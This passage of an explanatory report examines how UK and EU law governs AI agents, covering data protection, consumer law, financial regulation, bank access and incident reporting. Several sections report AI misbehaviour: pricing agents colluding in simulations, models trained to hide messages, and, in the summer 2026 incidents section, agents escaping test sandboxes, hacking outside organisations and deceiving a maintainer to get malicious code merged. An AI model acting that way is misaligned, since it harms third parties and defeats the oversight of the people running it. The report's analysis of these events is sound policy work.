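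Finally, the customer can ask for a copy of her data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted. These rights cover the agent's memory as well as the emails. If the agent has noted that she "often pays late" because it misread two reminders, the company has to be able to find and correct the note and any copy another agent has received. The ICO also expects organisations to keep records of agents' decisions and the reasons for them, and to assess the impact in advance when the risk to people is high.

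### The same duties in the EU

The UK's data protection law began as a copy of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the company would have nearly the same duties towards a customer in Madrid. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agents in February 2026. It likewise treats an agent as a means of processing data, for which the controller remains responsible. The AEPD pays particular attention to memory, advising organisations to keep the memories of different tasks separate and limit how long they last. For instance, the bill agent should not use what it learned from one customer's mailbox when it works in another's.

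In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued an opinion that covers the models behind agents. It said organisations that use a model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. A small company can't inspect the training data, so in practice it has to rely on the developer's documents and any findings by regulators.

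### Where UK law on automated decisions has moved away

UK and EU data protection law differ mainly in how they treat decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If a letting agency has an AI agent read applicants' emails and documents and reject those who don't meet its criteria, the rules on such decisions apply, because being refused a home is a significant effect.

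| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions using ordinary personal data | Allowed only if necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Allowed on almost any lawful basis, including the organisation's legitimate interests |
| Decisions using sensitive data, such as health data | Allowed only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest | Restricted to similar cases |
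| Safeguards | Information about the logic involved, and rights to comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene | Information about the decision, and the same three rights |

The agency would need to fit one of the three exceptions in Madrid, but in Manchester it could rely on its legitimate interest in choosing tenants efficiently, provided it told applicants about the decision and gave them a real chance to challenge it. UK law has moved from restricting these decisions in advance to letting people contest them afterwards. The change helps companies that want agents to act alone, but an applicant who wins a challenge after a week may find that somebody else has rented the flat.

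The agency could avoid these rules by involving a person, but only if the involvement is meaningful. Guidelines the EDPB has endorsed require that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the DRCF also rules out "tokenistic" involvement. A manager with 18 seconds for each application would probably not meet either standard.

EU law is also stricter about what counts as an automated decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. In Madrid, an agent that only scores tenants could therefore count as making the decision, even though an employee sends the rejection. UK courts may take that ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

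Both systems depend on somebody being able to identify the decision, which can be hard when an agent is involved. The letting agency's AI agent might ask an applicant for a missing payslip, get no answer because it used an old address, and close the file. The applicant would have lost the flat even though no step in the log would be labelled a rejection. The agency would have to treat closing a file as a decision and tell the applicant about it.

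### The CMA's guidance on consumer law

Businesses whose agents deal with the public must also treat consumers fairly. The main guidance is the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March and revised on 30 October. The March version already made a business responsible for an agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

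The CMA advises businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. Businesses should also design the agent to respect customers' rights and test that it does so before they use it. They should then monitor it and correct any problems quickly, especially when it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refunds. A British consumer who buys a toaster online can normally change their mind within 14 days of delivery, but has 30 days to reject it if it is faulty. Suppose a retailer's agent applies the 14-day limit to everyone, and this makes 2% of its decisions wrong. If it handles 500 requests a day, it wrongly refuses ten customers daily, or about 300 before a monthly review.

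If 2% of an agent's decisions were wrong and an employee checked 50 randomly chosen decisions every day, the chance of finding at least one error would be about 64% on the first day (1 − 0.98^50) and over 99.9% after a week. Regular checks of a small sample can therefore catch a common error within days, though a rare one could go unnoticed for months.

The CMA calls this kind of checking a "human in the loop", but its examples are regular reviews of what the agent has done. In the NCSC's terms, that is closer to a human on the loop, or out of it altogether. The CMA's wording therefore does not imply that consumer law requires a retailer to have a person approve every refund.

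In another example, a business that uses an agent to find the cheapest deals has to disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The household bill agent would need to make the same disclosures. Otherwise a customer might believe that it had found the cheapest broadband when it had compared only the companies that pay it commission.

The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law it explains is. According to Pinsent Masons, since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a business has broken consumer law, order redress and impose a fine without first going to court. The maximum fine, which doesn't include compensation for customers, is 10% of worldwide turnover. Under UK data protection law the maximum is 4% or £17.5 million,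 whichever is higher, so the CMA's maximum is higher for any company with a turnover above £175 million.

These rules protect consumers, so they don't help the wholesaler if a vendor exaggerates how secure its invoice agent is. The wholesaler would have to rely on its contract and on general commercial law.

### Agents that raise prices together

The DRCF published its foresight paper on agents on 31 March, after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. The paper includes evidence from simulations in which agents colluded without being told to.

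The DRCF cites *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had LLM agents set prices for competing products over many rounds. Each agent could see past prices and was told to maximise its own long-run profit. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. In another study the DRCF cites, agents that allocated resources among several products divided the markets among themselves.

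Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) also mentions agents that steal credentials, fabricate emails and hide messages in ordinary text. In the hidden-message research that the DRCF describes, people had covertly trained the models to hide messages, whereas the pricing agents raised prices without such training. The DRCF stresses that all the collusion results come from simulations with simplified markets, so they don't show that agents have raised prices in real shops.

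If two retailers' agents merely watched each other's prices and learned not to undercut them, competition law might not prohibit it. The main UK prohibition covers agreements and concerted practices between businesses, and in this case there may be neither. The CMA can investigate a whole market and impose remedies without proving that anyone broke the law, but that is slow, and consumers would pay higher prices in the meantime.

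### From the foresight paper to Meta's Muse

After the March paper, the DRCF's members became more direct as companies prepared to sell personal agents, which act for individuals across their email, shopping and other accounts. In June the DRCF asked for evidence on consumers' attitudes to the risks of AI in its *Call for Input* (2026). On 30 October its four members issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents.

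On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the minister for AI, setting out what they expect of companies that launch personal agents (DRCF (2026)). In a passage quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore (2026)), they complained that some companies had not approached all the relevant regulators early or openly. Neither the statement nor the letter creates a legal duty to consult regulators before a launch.

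Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later. The ICO, the CMA and the FCA all responded within hours (Faisal, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*, 2026). The FCA warned about agents that provide financial services, as The News International reported in *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026).

The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the regulator spoke to Meta before the launch and told it that both users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The requirement covers the wider public because people who have never signed up to Muse will write to people who have. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. The ICO didn't approve Muse, and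 UK law didn't require it to.

Ofcom could also regulate some personal agents. The DRCF explains that an agent which searches several websites may count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of users coming across illegal content, such as a fraudulent shop. Whether a particular agent qualifies depends on the facts.

### Is existing law enough?

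The regulators are right that existing law covers agents. Their claim that this law is a strong foundation and can adapt is harder to judge. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that the DRCF itself acknowledged in April that agents were outpacing existing oversight and making liability, consent and control less clear.

The biggest gap raised in the DRCF's consultation is that nobody may be able to tell who is responsible when several organisations' agents work together. Suppose the customer's bill agent asks a comparison company's agent for offers. That agent passes her details to a broadband supplier's agent, which combines them with data from a fourth company and quotes her a higher price. Each company may believe that another is the controller for the combined data. The customer has rights against the controller, but she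 doesn't know that the fourth company exists. The DRCF accepts that such chains could make it harder to establish who the controller is and where to complain.

Regulators could narrow this gap under existing law by requiring each company to record what its agent received and passed on. The DRCF also suggests that "transparency agents" might one day monitor transactions and keep an audit trail. But a regulator can only trace a transaction through the whole chain if every company keeps records, and some of the companies may be outside the UK.

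Respondents asked the regulators to consider the responsibilities of companies that build models and agents. Data protection law binds controllers and processors, but not a company that supplies software and never handles personal data. Customers who run a model on their own computers therefore have a security duty under that law, but the model's developer may have none, even if the model is easy to hijack.

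Critics outside the consultation want new legislation. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, calls for an adequately resourced independent regulator and binding duties on everyone from developers to users of AI. Its signatories complain that the government missed a 14 November deadline to respond to a parliamentary committee's report on AI and human rights. They argue mostly from discrimination by AI systems in general, so they are less specific about agents than the DRCF's respondents were.

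Loosemore says no senior figure had set out government policy on how public services should deal with agents that act for citizens, for example by applying for a benefit. A mistake there could have worse consequences than buying the wrong broadband package, and rules designed for shopping may not suit public services.

The UK government has not ruled out legislation. In September the AI minister told a parliamentary committee that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In the EU, which already has an AI Act, two groups that advise the European Commission argued on 16 November that traditional safeguards are no longer enough (DG Humana, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*, 2026). They want stronger testing and oversight for AI that is highly autonomous or whose actions are hard to reverse. UK data protection and consumer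 law have no general requirement for an outsider to test an agent of this kind before it goes on sale.

Existing law therefore works best when one organisation runs one agent and anyone harmed can identify both. It is weaker when responsibility is spread along a chain of organisations, or when the harm comes from several agents that each appear to behave lawfully.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no UK regulator appears to have fined a company over an AI agent's conduct. The ICO has preferred to seek commitments, and on 8 October it announced that ten AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the changes mainly concern clearer explanations of how developers train models on personal data and easier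 ways for people to use their rights. The changes don't deal with what agents do after launch.

The ICO also contacted several developers after reports that agents had got round their safeguards, and asked businesses for evidence on how they control agents. That call closed on 20 November, so any conclusions will come too late for the companies that launched agents this autumn. Meanwhile, the ICO can learn from Meta's voluntary reports on Muse, and could use its legal powers to demand information if Meta stopped supplying them.

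## How are financial regulators dealing with agents?

Most companies can launch an agent in the UK without asking a regulator, but a company that moves other people's money or advises them on investments generally needs permission first, whether it uses staff or software. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has long said it won't write rules specifically for AI, so it applies its general rules to agents. The EU has more detailed rules on financial companies' technology. In both places, a bank may struggle to tell whether a customer authorised what an agent did with their money.

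Financial companies have mostly kept their own agents away from payments. On 26 October, the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the survey's detailed questions had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given any agent broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments.

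### When an agent needs the FCA's permission

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, is for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, explains that a company is likely to need permission once its agent goes beyond giving information and starts acting. This is a rough guide, because recommending a particular investment to someone can need permission even if the agent never handles their money.

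Suppose a technology company sells an agent to a customer who has £20,000 in a current account that pays no interest. Whether the company needs permission depends on what the agent does for her.

| What the agent does | Activity that may need permission |
|---|---|
| Compares published savings rates | Usually none, though the rules on financial promotions may apply |
| Reads her balances at several banks | Account information service |
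| Instructs her bank to move money | Payment initiation service |
| Recommends a particular investment fund | Investment advice |
| Finds her a loan | Credit broking |
| Holds her money in a digital wallet | Issuing electronic money or another payment service |

A company can't avoid these rules by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities are regulated. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA accepts that it can be hard to tell whether an activity is regulated when a model uses personal context. The sentence "Share funds suit people who are saving for ten years" is general information on a website, but it could amount to personal advice if it comes from an agent that has just read the customer's payslips and pension statement.

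An agent may also start outside the rules and come under them later, for example when an update lets a rate comparison tool make transfers. The FCA intends to keep checking how these products change. Carrying on a regulated activity without permission is a criminal offence, and the FCA says it will intervene if necessary.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to supervise. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, found that about 26% of UK consumers trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Few of them realised they would have no formal route to redress if the advice was bad. Mills recommends that the FCA "secure and adapt" the boundary of regulation, but the FCA can't redraw that boundary alone.

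### What authorised firms have to do

A bank remains responsible for its agent even if another company built it, as under consumer law. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and help them pursue their financial objectives. Firms must also monitor how customers fare and fix problems.

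Under the senior managers regime, named individuals are responsible for parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager isn't automatically liable for every mistake an agent makes, but one who approved an agent and never asked for its error rate would have a weak defence. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the FCA would apply both regimes to agents, as reported in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). No firm told Mills that the senior managers regime should change, though many were working out how to comply as they automated more.

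The FCA gives more practical help in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice published on 19 October and updated on 1 December. According to a law firm's analysis reproduced in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the collection covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience. O'Hanlon reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits.

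### An agent that moves a customer's savings

Suppose the technology company obtains permission to read the customer's accounts and initiate payments. The customer tells the agent to keep £3,000 in her current account and move the rest to her 4% savings account at another bank. The agent moves £17,000, which would earn her about £680 a year before tax. Mills estimates that UK consumers hold £300 billion in low-interest accounts, so agents like this could benefit many people.

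Two days later, a £5,000 tax payment fails because her current account holds only £3,000. The agent followed her instruction, but the company could easily have foreseen the problem. To meet the Consumer Duty, the company could make the agent check for upcoming bills and ask her before any unusually large transfer. It could also measure how many customers miss a payment in the week after a transfer. If 50 out of 10,000 customers missed one, the company could not justify ignoring them, even if customers gained several hundred pounds on average.

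The customer also has to understand how much authority she has given the agent. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA advises consumers that they can limit this authority by approving each transaction or by letting the agent act within limits set in advance. Hers could be a minimum balance, a maximum transfer and a list of permitted accounts. As with the wholesaler's invoice agent, software outside the model should enforce the list, so that a successful prompt injection can't send her money to a fraudster.

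If a bank offered this agent, a senior manager would be personally accountable for it. The senior managers regime has generally not covered companies authorised only for payment services, so the Consumer Duty might protect customers of such a start-up without any senior manager being personally accountable.

Regulators who supervise each firm separately may also miss the effects of many agents acting at once. Mills warns that firms using similar models could lead to herding, and that constantly moving money could in theory change how banks price savings. If agents moved a tenth of the £300 billion after the same change in rates, banks would have to replace £30 billion of deposits, perhaps within hours. Mills therefore recommends that the FCA use AI to look for patterns across firms.

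### Live testing with the FCA

The FCA has two programmes for firms that want help with testing. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still experimenting, and AI Live Testing is for those ready to try a system with real customers or business clients. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, provides the technical support.

NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more firms, including Barclays, Lloyds Banking Group's Scottish Widows, Experian and UBS, and they began testing in April. Their projects include "agentic payments", customer identity checks and money laundering detection.

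The second group finishes testing at the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The October guidance already draws on lessons from the programme. But firms chose to apply and the FCA selected from the applicants, so even good results would be weak evidence about agents from companies that never sought help.

The FCA is also planning an Agentic Policy Sprint, in which firms, technology providers and policymakers will work on the remaining questions. It had not set a date when it announced the sprint in November.

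### The Bank of England on human review

The Bank of England is responsible for financial stability, and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), checks that banks and insurers are sound. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, told a central banking conference in Sintra that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she added that relying on a person to review an agent's every action was unlikely to be realistic.

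In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported a similar view from executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body. They suggested that overall accountability mattered more than having a person in the loop. On this view, a bank could let an agent make small transfers without approval, provided somebody was accountable for the agent's limits and results.

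That accountability is of little use if nobody checks the results. In the Bank's survey, 94% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had a firm-wide AI policy or standard, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

### Can banks validate an agent like any other model?

The PRA's main expectations on models are in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA expects these banks to keep an inventory of all their models, classify them by risk, govern and develop them carefully, and limit the harm from model errors. People independent of a model's developers should validate it.

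To validate a credit-scoring model, a bank can change an applicant's income and see how the score changes. Agents are harder to validate because they choose a series of actions. An agent with ten tools that makes five tool calls has 100,000 possible sequences (10^5), before counting the different data it might send to each tool. The validator can't try them all, and the agent may choose a different sequence next time.

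At roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026) in February, several participants said the traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as agents spread. They doubted that banks could keep relying on an understanding of how a model turns inputs into outputs. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this advisory group discussed how SS1/23 applies to prompts and to the software that retrieves information for a model. These parts matter because changing the savings agent's minimum balance from £3,000 to £300 could harm customers even if the model stayed the same.

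In a letter to the Chancellor on 1 April, Breeden and Woods reported that most participants in the Bank of England's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules or guidance specific to AI. This was the participants' view, not Bank policy. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, but their doubts about validation suggest they may need clearer guidance. The PRA made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, and the consortium is due to report on subjects including agents, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

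### The EU's rules on financial technology

A bank in Madrid that offers the savings agent has to comply with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms since January 2025. It has no special rules for AI, but an agent is part of a firm's information and communication technology (ICT), which DORA regulates in detail.

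Under DORA, the bank's board has ultimate responsibility for **ICT risk management**. The bank must keep an inventory of its systems, detect unusual activity, control changes and be able to restore its services after a failure. It must also limit access to what approved work requires, which makes least privilege a legal requirement for the bank's savings agent, whether or not the agent handles personal data.

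**Testing** must cover, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. Authorities also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. For the savings agent, testers might plant instructions on a website the agent reads and see whether it moves money. The AI Act requires nothing this close to a real attack from a vendor that assesses its own recruitment agent. But a test every three years, like an annual audit, would miss most changes of model.

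DORA also covers suppliers. A bank must keep a register of its ICT contracts, and those contracts must include certain terms on security and termination. For critical or important functions, the bank also needs audit rights and an exit plan. If the savings agent depends on a single developer's model, the bank should know how it would keep serving customers if that developer withdrew the model.

The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, can designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they published their first list of 19, which included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and fine them for refusing to cooperate. They can only recommend security improvements, but if a supplier ignores a serious risk, national authorities can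 make banks stop using its service.

A bank that uses a model through one of those clouds therefore has a supplier under EU oversight, while a bank that buys the same model directly from its developer may not. The overseer examines the supplier's resilience but doesn't certify that the model resists prompt injection.

The European authorities have also published guidance on AI in general. The securities authority said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions made with AI, and the insurance authority published an opinion on governing AI systems in August 2025. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, included their use of AI, particularly generative AI, in its priorities for 2026 to 2028. None of these documents sets a test that an agent must pass.

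### Why banks are blocking customers' agents

The rules above mostly concern agents that financial companies offer. Customers may also use their own agents, and in November 2026 Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide and NatWest moved to block these from customer accounts. US banks had begun imposing similar restrictions by October because of unauthorised transactions, security risks and uncertainty over who is liable for payments, according to International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026).

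UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, had already told the DRCF in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) that it was unclear who would be liable when an agent acted for a consumer.

The banks have reason to be cautious, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password is hard to tell apart from the customer, or from a thief who has stolen the password. A full login may also let the agent do far more than the customer intended, such as adding a new payee.

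The case for access is that customers own the money and could get more from it. Mills found that one in five UK adults were already open to letting AI make decisions for them, and thinks agents could help people who rarely switch accounts or take advice. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since the savings agent moves money out of an account on which the bank pays no interest. Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest have taken part in the FCA's live testing, so a block on outside agents could leave customers with only their own bank's agent.

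British law already provides a safer way to access bank accounts. Under open banking, an authorised company can read accounts and initiate payments through a dedicated connection that identifies it to the bank. Since 2022, the nine largest current account providers, including all five of these banks, have also had to support "sweeping", which lets an authorised company move money automatically between a customer's own accounts within limits the customer has approved. The savings agent could use sweeping to move the £17,000 without seeing a password. But it might be unable to move the money back, because many savings accounts are outside these rules.

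A bank can refuse access to an authorised company only for justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent activity, and must report the refusal to the FCA. Banks can therefore easily defend blocking agents that log in with customers' passwords, but would find it much harder to justify blocking authorised open banking companies just because they run agents.

### Did the customer authorise the payment?

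Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that it was authenticated, correctly recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. A record that somebody used the customer's login isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

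The rules for approving online payments don't fit agents well. Banks generally have to check the payer's identity in two ways, such as a password and a phone, and link the approval to a particular amount and payee. But a customer who tells an agent to find the best savings rate doesn't yet know the amount or payee of the transfer the agent will later make.

Suppose the customer allows the agent to transfer up to £17,000 to her own savings account. She has then authorised a £17,000 transfer to that account, even if she later regrets it. If the agent pays a fraudster's account instead, she hasn't authorised the payment and has a strong claim to a refund. The bank would normally refund her first and could then recover the money from the agent's company if that company was at fault.

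If she instead gave the agent her password and told it to put her money wherever it would earn most, the bank could argue that she had authorised any payment the agent made. It could also refuse a refund by claiming that sharing her password was grossly negligent. Since October 2024, a separate UK scheme has required banks to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000, but it is unclear whether this covers cases where the fraudster tricked only the agent.

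The FCA has asked firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. According to Albu, it has also asked them to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on.

One technical answer is a signed mandate, in which the customer would use a cryptographic key on her phone to sign a statement of the maximum amount, the permitted accounts and an expiry date. The agent would present the mandate with each payment, and the bank would reject any payment outside its terms. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses such mandates. A signed mandate would give the bank much better evidence than a login record, provided that the agent couldn't use the key. But if the customer signed only "find the best rate", the signature would not show whether she had agreed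 to lock up £17,000 for a year.

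## What happens when an agent causes a security incident?

When an agent leaks personal data or breaks into another company's computers, the companies involved may have to tell the authorities, in some cases within 24 hours. The main EU laws contain six such duties, and the UK is expanding its own. None of these duties clearly required OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI to report the incidents their agents caused in the summer of 2026, but all three disclosed them.

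### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of their environments during cyber security tests and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and Anthropic's hacked three outside organisations. On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people.

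On 7 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the incidents to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). In each one, people left an agent to work on a task for hours or days with little or no supervision. Across the incidents, agents got round technical controls, accessed real systems they were not supposed to and tried to persuade real people to act for them. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended.

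All of this happened in testing or development. Some testers had weakened the safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do. Some had also set up the environment wrongly, or set tasks that could not be completed as instructed. In some cases they had told the models that everything was a simulation, and the models kept acting as if this were true after they reached the real internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the most detail. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that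 an earlier one had left behind, so nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived people to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In several cases, however, it considered the margin between failure and success narrow because the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

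The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. AISI missed it earlier because it had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. Once it noticed, it stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, checking that the agents' tasks can be solved as intended, and reviewing old tests for similar behaviour. Its evaluators must now justify giving an agent internet access.

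AISI also plans an independent review by METR, which matters because most of the public evidence comes from the organisations whose agents caused the incidents. METR's president, Chris Painter, argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done.

In August, 51 Democrats in the US House of Representatives signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how the agents had escaped (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not seeking compensation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely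 without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

Narayan told Parliament that the NCSC's recommended controls, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also said the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. If both statements are right, an organisation could meet those standards and still be exposed to such an incident.

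### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK government's main legislative response is a Bill it introduced on 12 November 2025, before any of these incidents, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Bill amends the NIS Regulations, which cover operators of essential services and some online services, such as cloud computing.

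The Bill adds larger data centres and larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes two further groups. The Bill covers load controllers, which manage the flow of electricity to smart appliances such as car chargers, if they control at least 300 megawatts. Regulators could also designate suppliers as critical if their failure could disrupt the economy or daily life. The government's examples include companies that supply diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies.

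The regime does not treat AI developers as a separate group. A regulator might designate the vendor of a maintenance agent if several electricity companies depended on it, but the wholesaler and its invoice agent would not be covered.

As introduced, the Bill lets regulators inspect the organisations they regulate, demand information from them and fine them. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also lets ministers give an organisation directions when there is a risk to national security.

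### The clause on AI agents

On 12 October the government announced it was considering how to strengthen the Bill. The minister gave three examples in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026): identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that spread across organisations, and investigating incidents so that others can learn from them. A week later the government tabled a new clause covering "loss of oversight or control of an AI agent".

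The House of Lords agreed the clause on 26 October, at report stage. The bill still needed a third reading in the Lords, the Commons' agreement to the Lords' changes, and royal assent. Even then, later regulations would have to supply most of the practical detail. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government plans secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

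Those regulations will need to explain how serious a loss of oversight has to be. The phrase is potentially much wider than "loss of control", which the EU code of practice defines as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. AISI did not oversee what its agents were doing for up to three days, but it had not lost control of them in the EU sense, because they never escaped their sandbox and AISI stopped them within an hour of noticing the problem.

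On a broad reading, an invoice agent that splits a payment to avoid a manager's approval has also escaped oversight. If a regulated company had to report every such event, its regulator would receive many reports about small sums. A threshold based on possible harm to an essential service would exclude these events, but might also exclude early signs of a more serious problem.

### Too much power, or too little?

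Smith reads the clause as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and also objects to how late the government introduced it. It came at the last stage when Parliament normally makes substantial changes, and Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it.

The dates support this objection. MPs debated new clauses to the Bill on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). This clause did not exist until four months later, by which time peers had also finished their detailed work in committee. Later regulations will not fully make up for this, because Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them.

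Peers had already raised concerns about the powers the Bill gives ministers. In UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing ministers' power to change by regulation the consultation and scrutiny required for a code of practice. He was following a recommendation from a Lords committee that examines delegated powers. That power could let ministers weaken the checks on the code, which may one day contain rules for agents.

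The government says it will work out the measures with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. A definition of an AI agent written into an Act in 2026 might be out of date by 2028, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the detail until later. But it justifies flexible technical definitions better than it justifies leaving open which companies ministers may inspect.

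Smith's other objection is that Britain depends on foreign models for its cyber defence. Researchers had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If developers responded to British inspections by withholding their models, British companies might find such flaws after attackers do. Smith points out that regulation already delays some models in Britain. These delays show that developers do hold models back, but most concerned personal data, so they don't show how developers would respond to security inspections.

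Other critics wanted the Bill to go further. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would have allowed regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, during an AI emergency. The Commons did not add it to the Bill. In September, peers again called for emergency powers of this kind, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

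Supporters of a shutdown power can point out that ministers would have no time to pass a law during an emergency. A company might hesitate to switch off a profitable system, or disagree that it was dangerous. But a British order would be of limited use if the model ran in an American data centre, as many of the models behind British companies' agents do. Kelly argues that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. Shutting down a whole data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the agent.

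A minister could arguably already use the Bill's national security directions to make an electricity company disconnect a dangerous agent. This power would be narrower than Sobel's proposal, because it would apply only if there were a risk to national security and the Bill covered whoever ran the agent.

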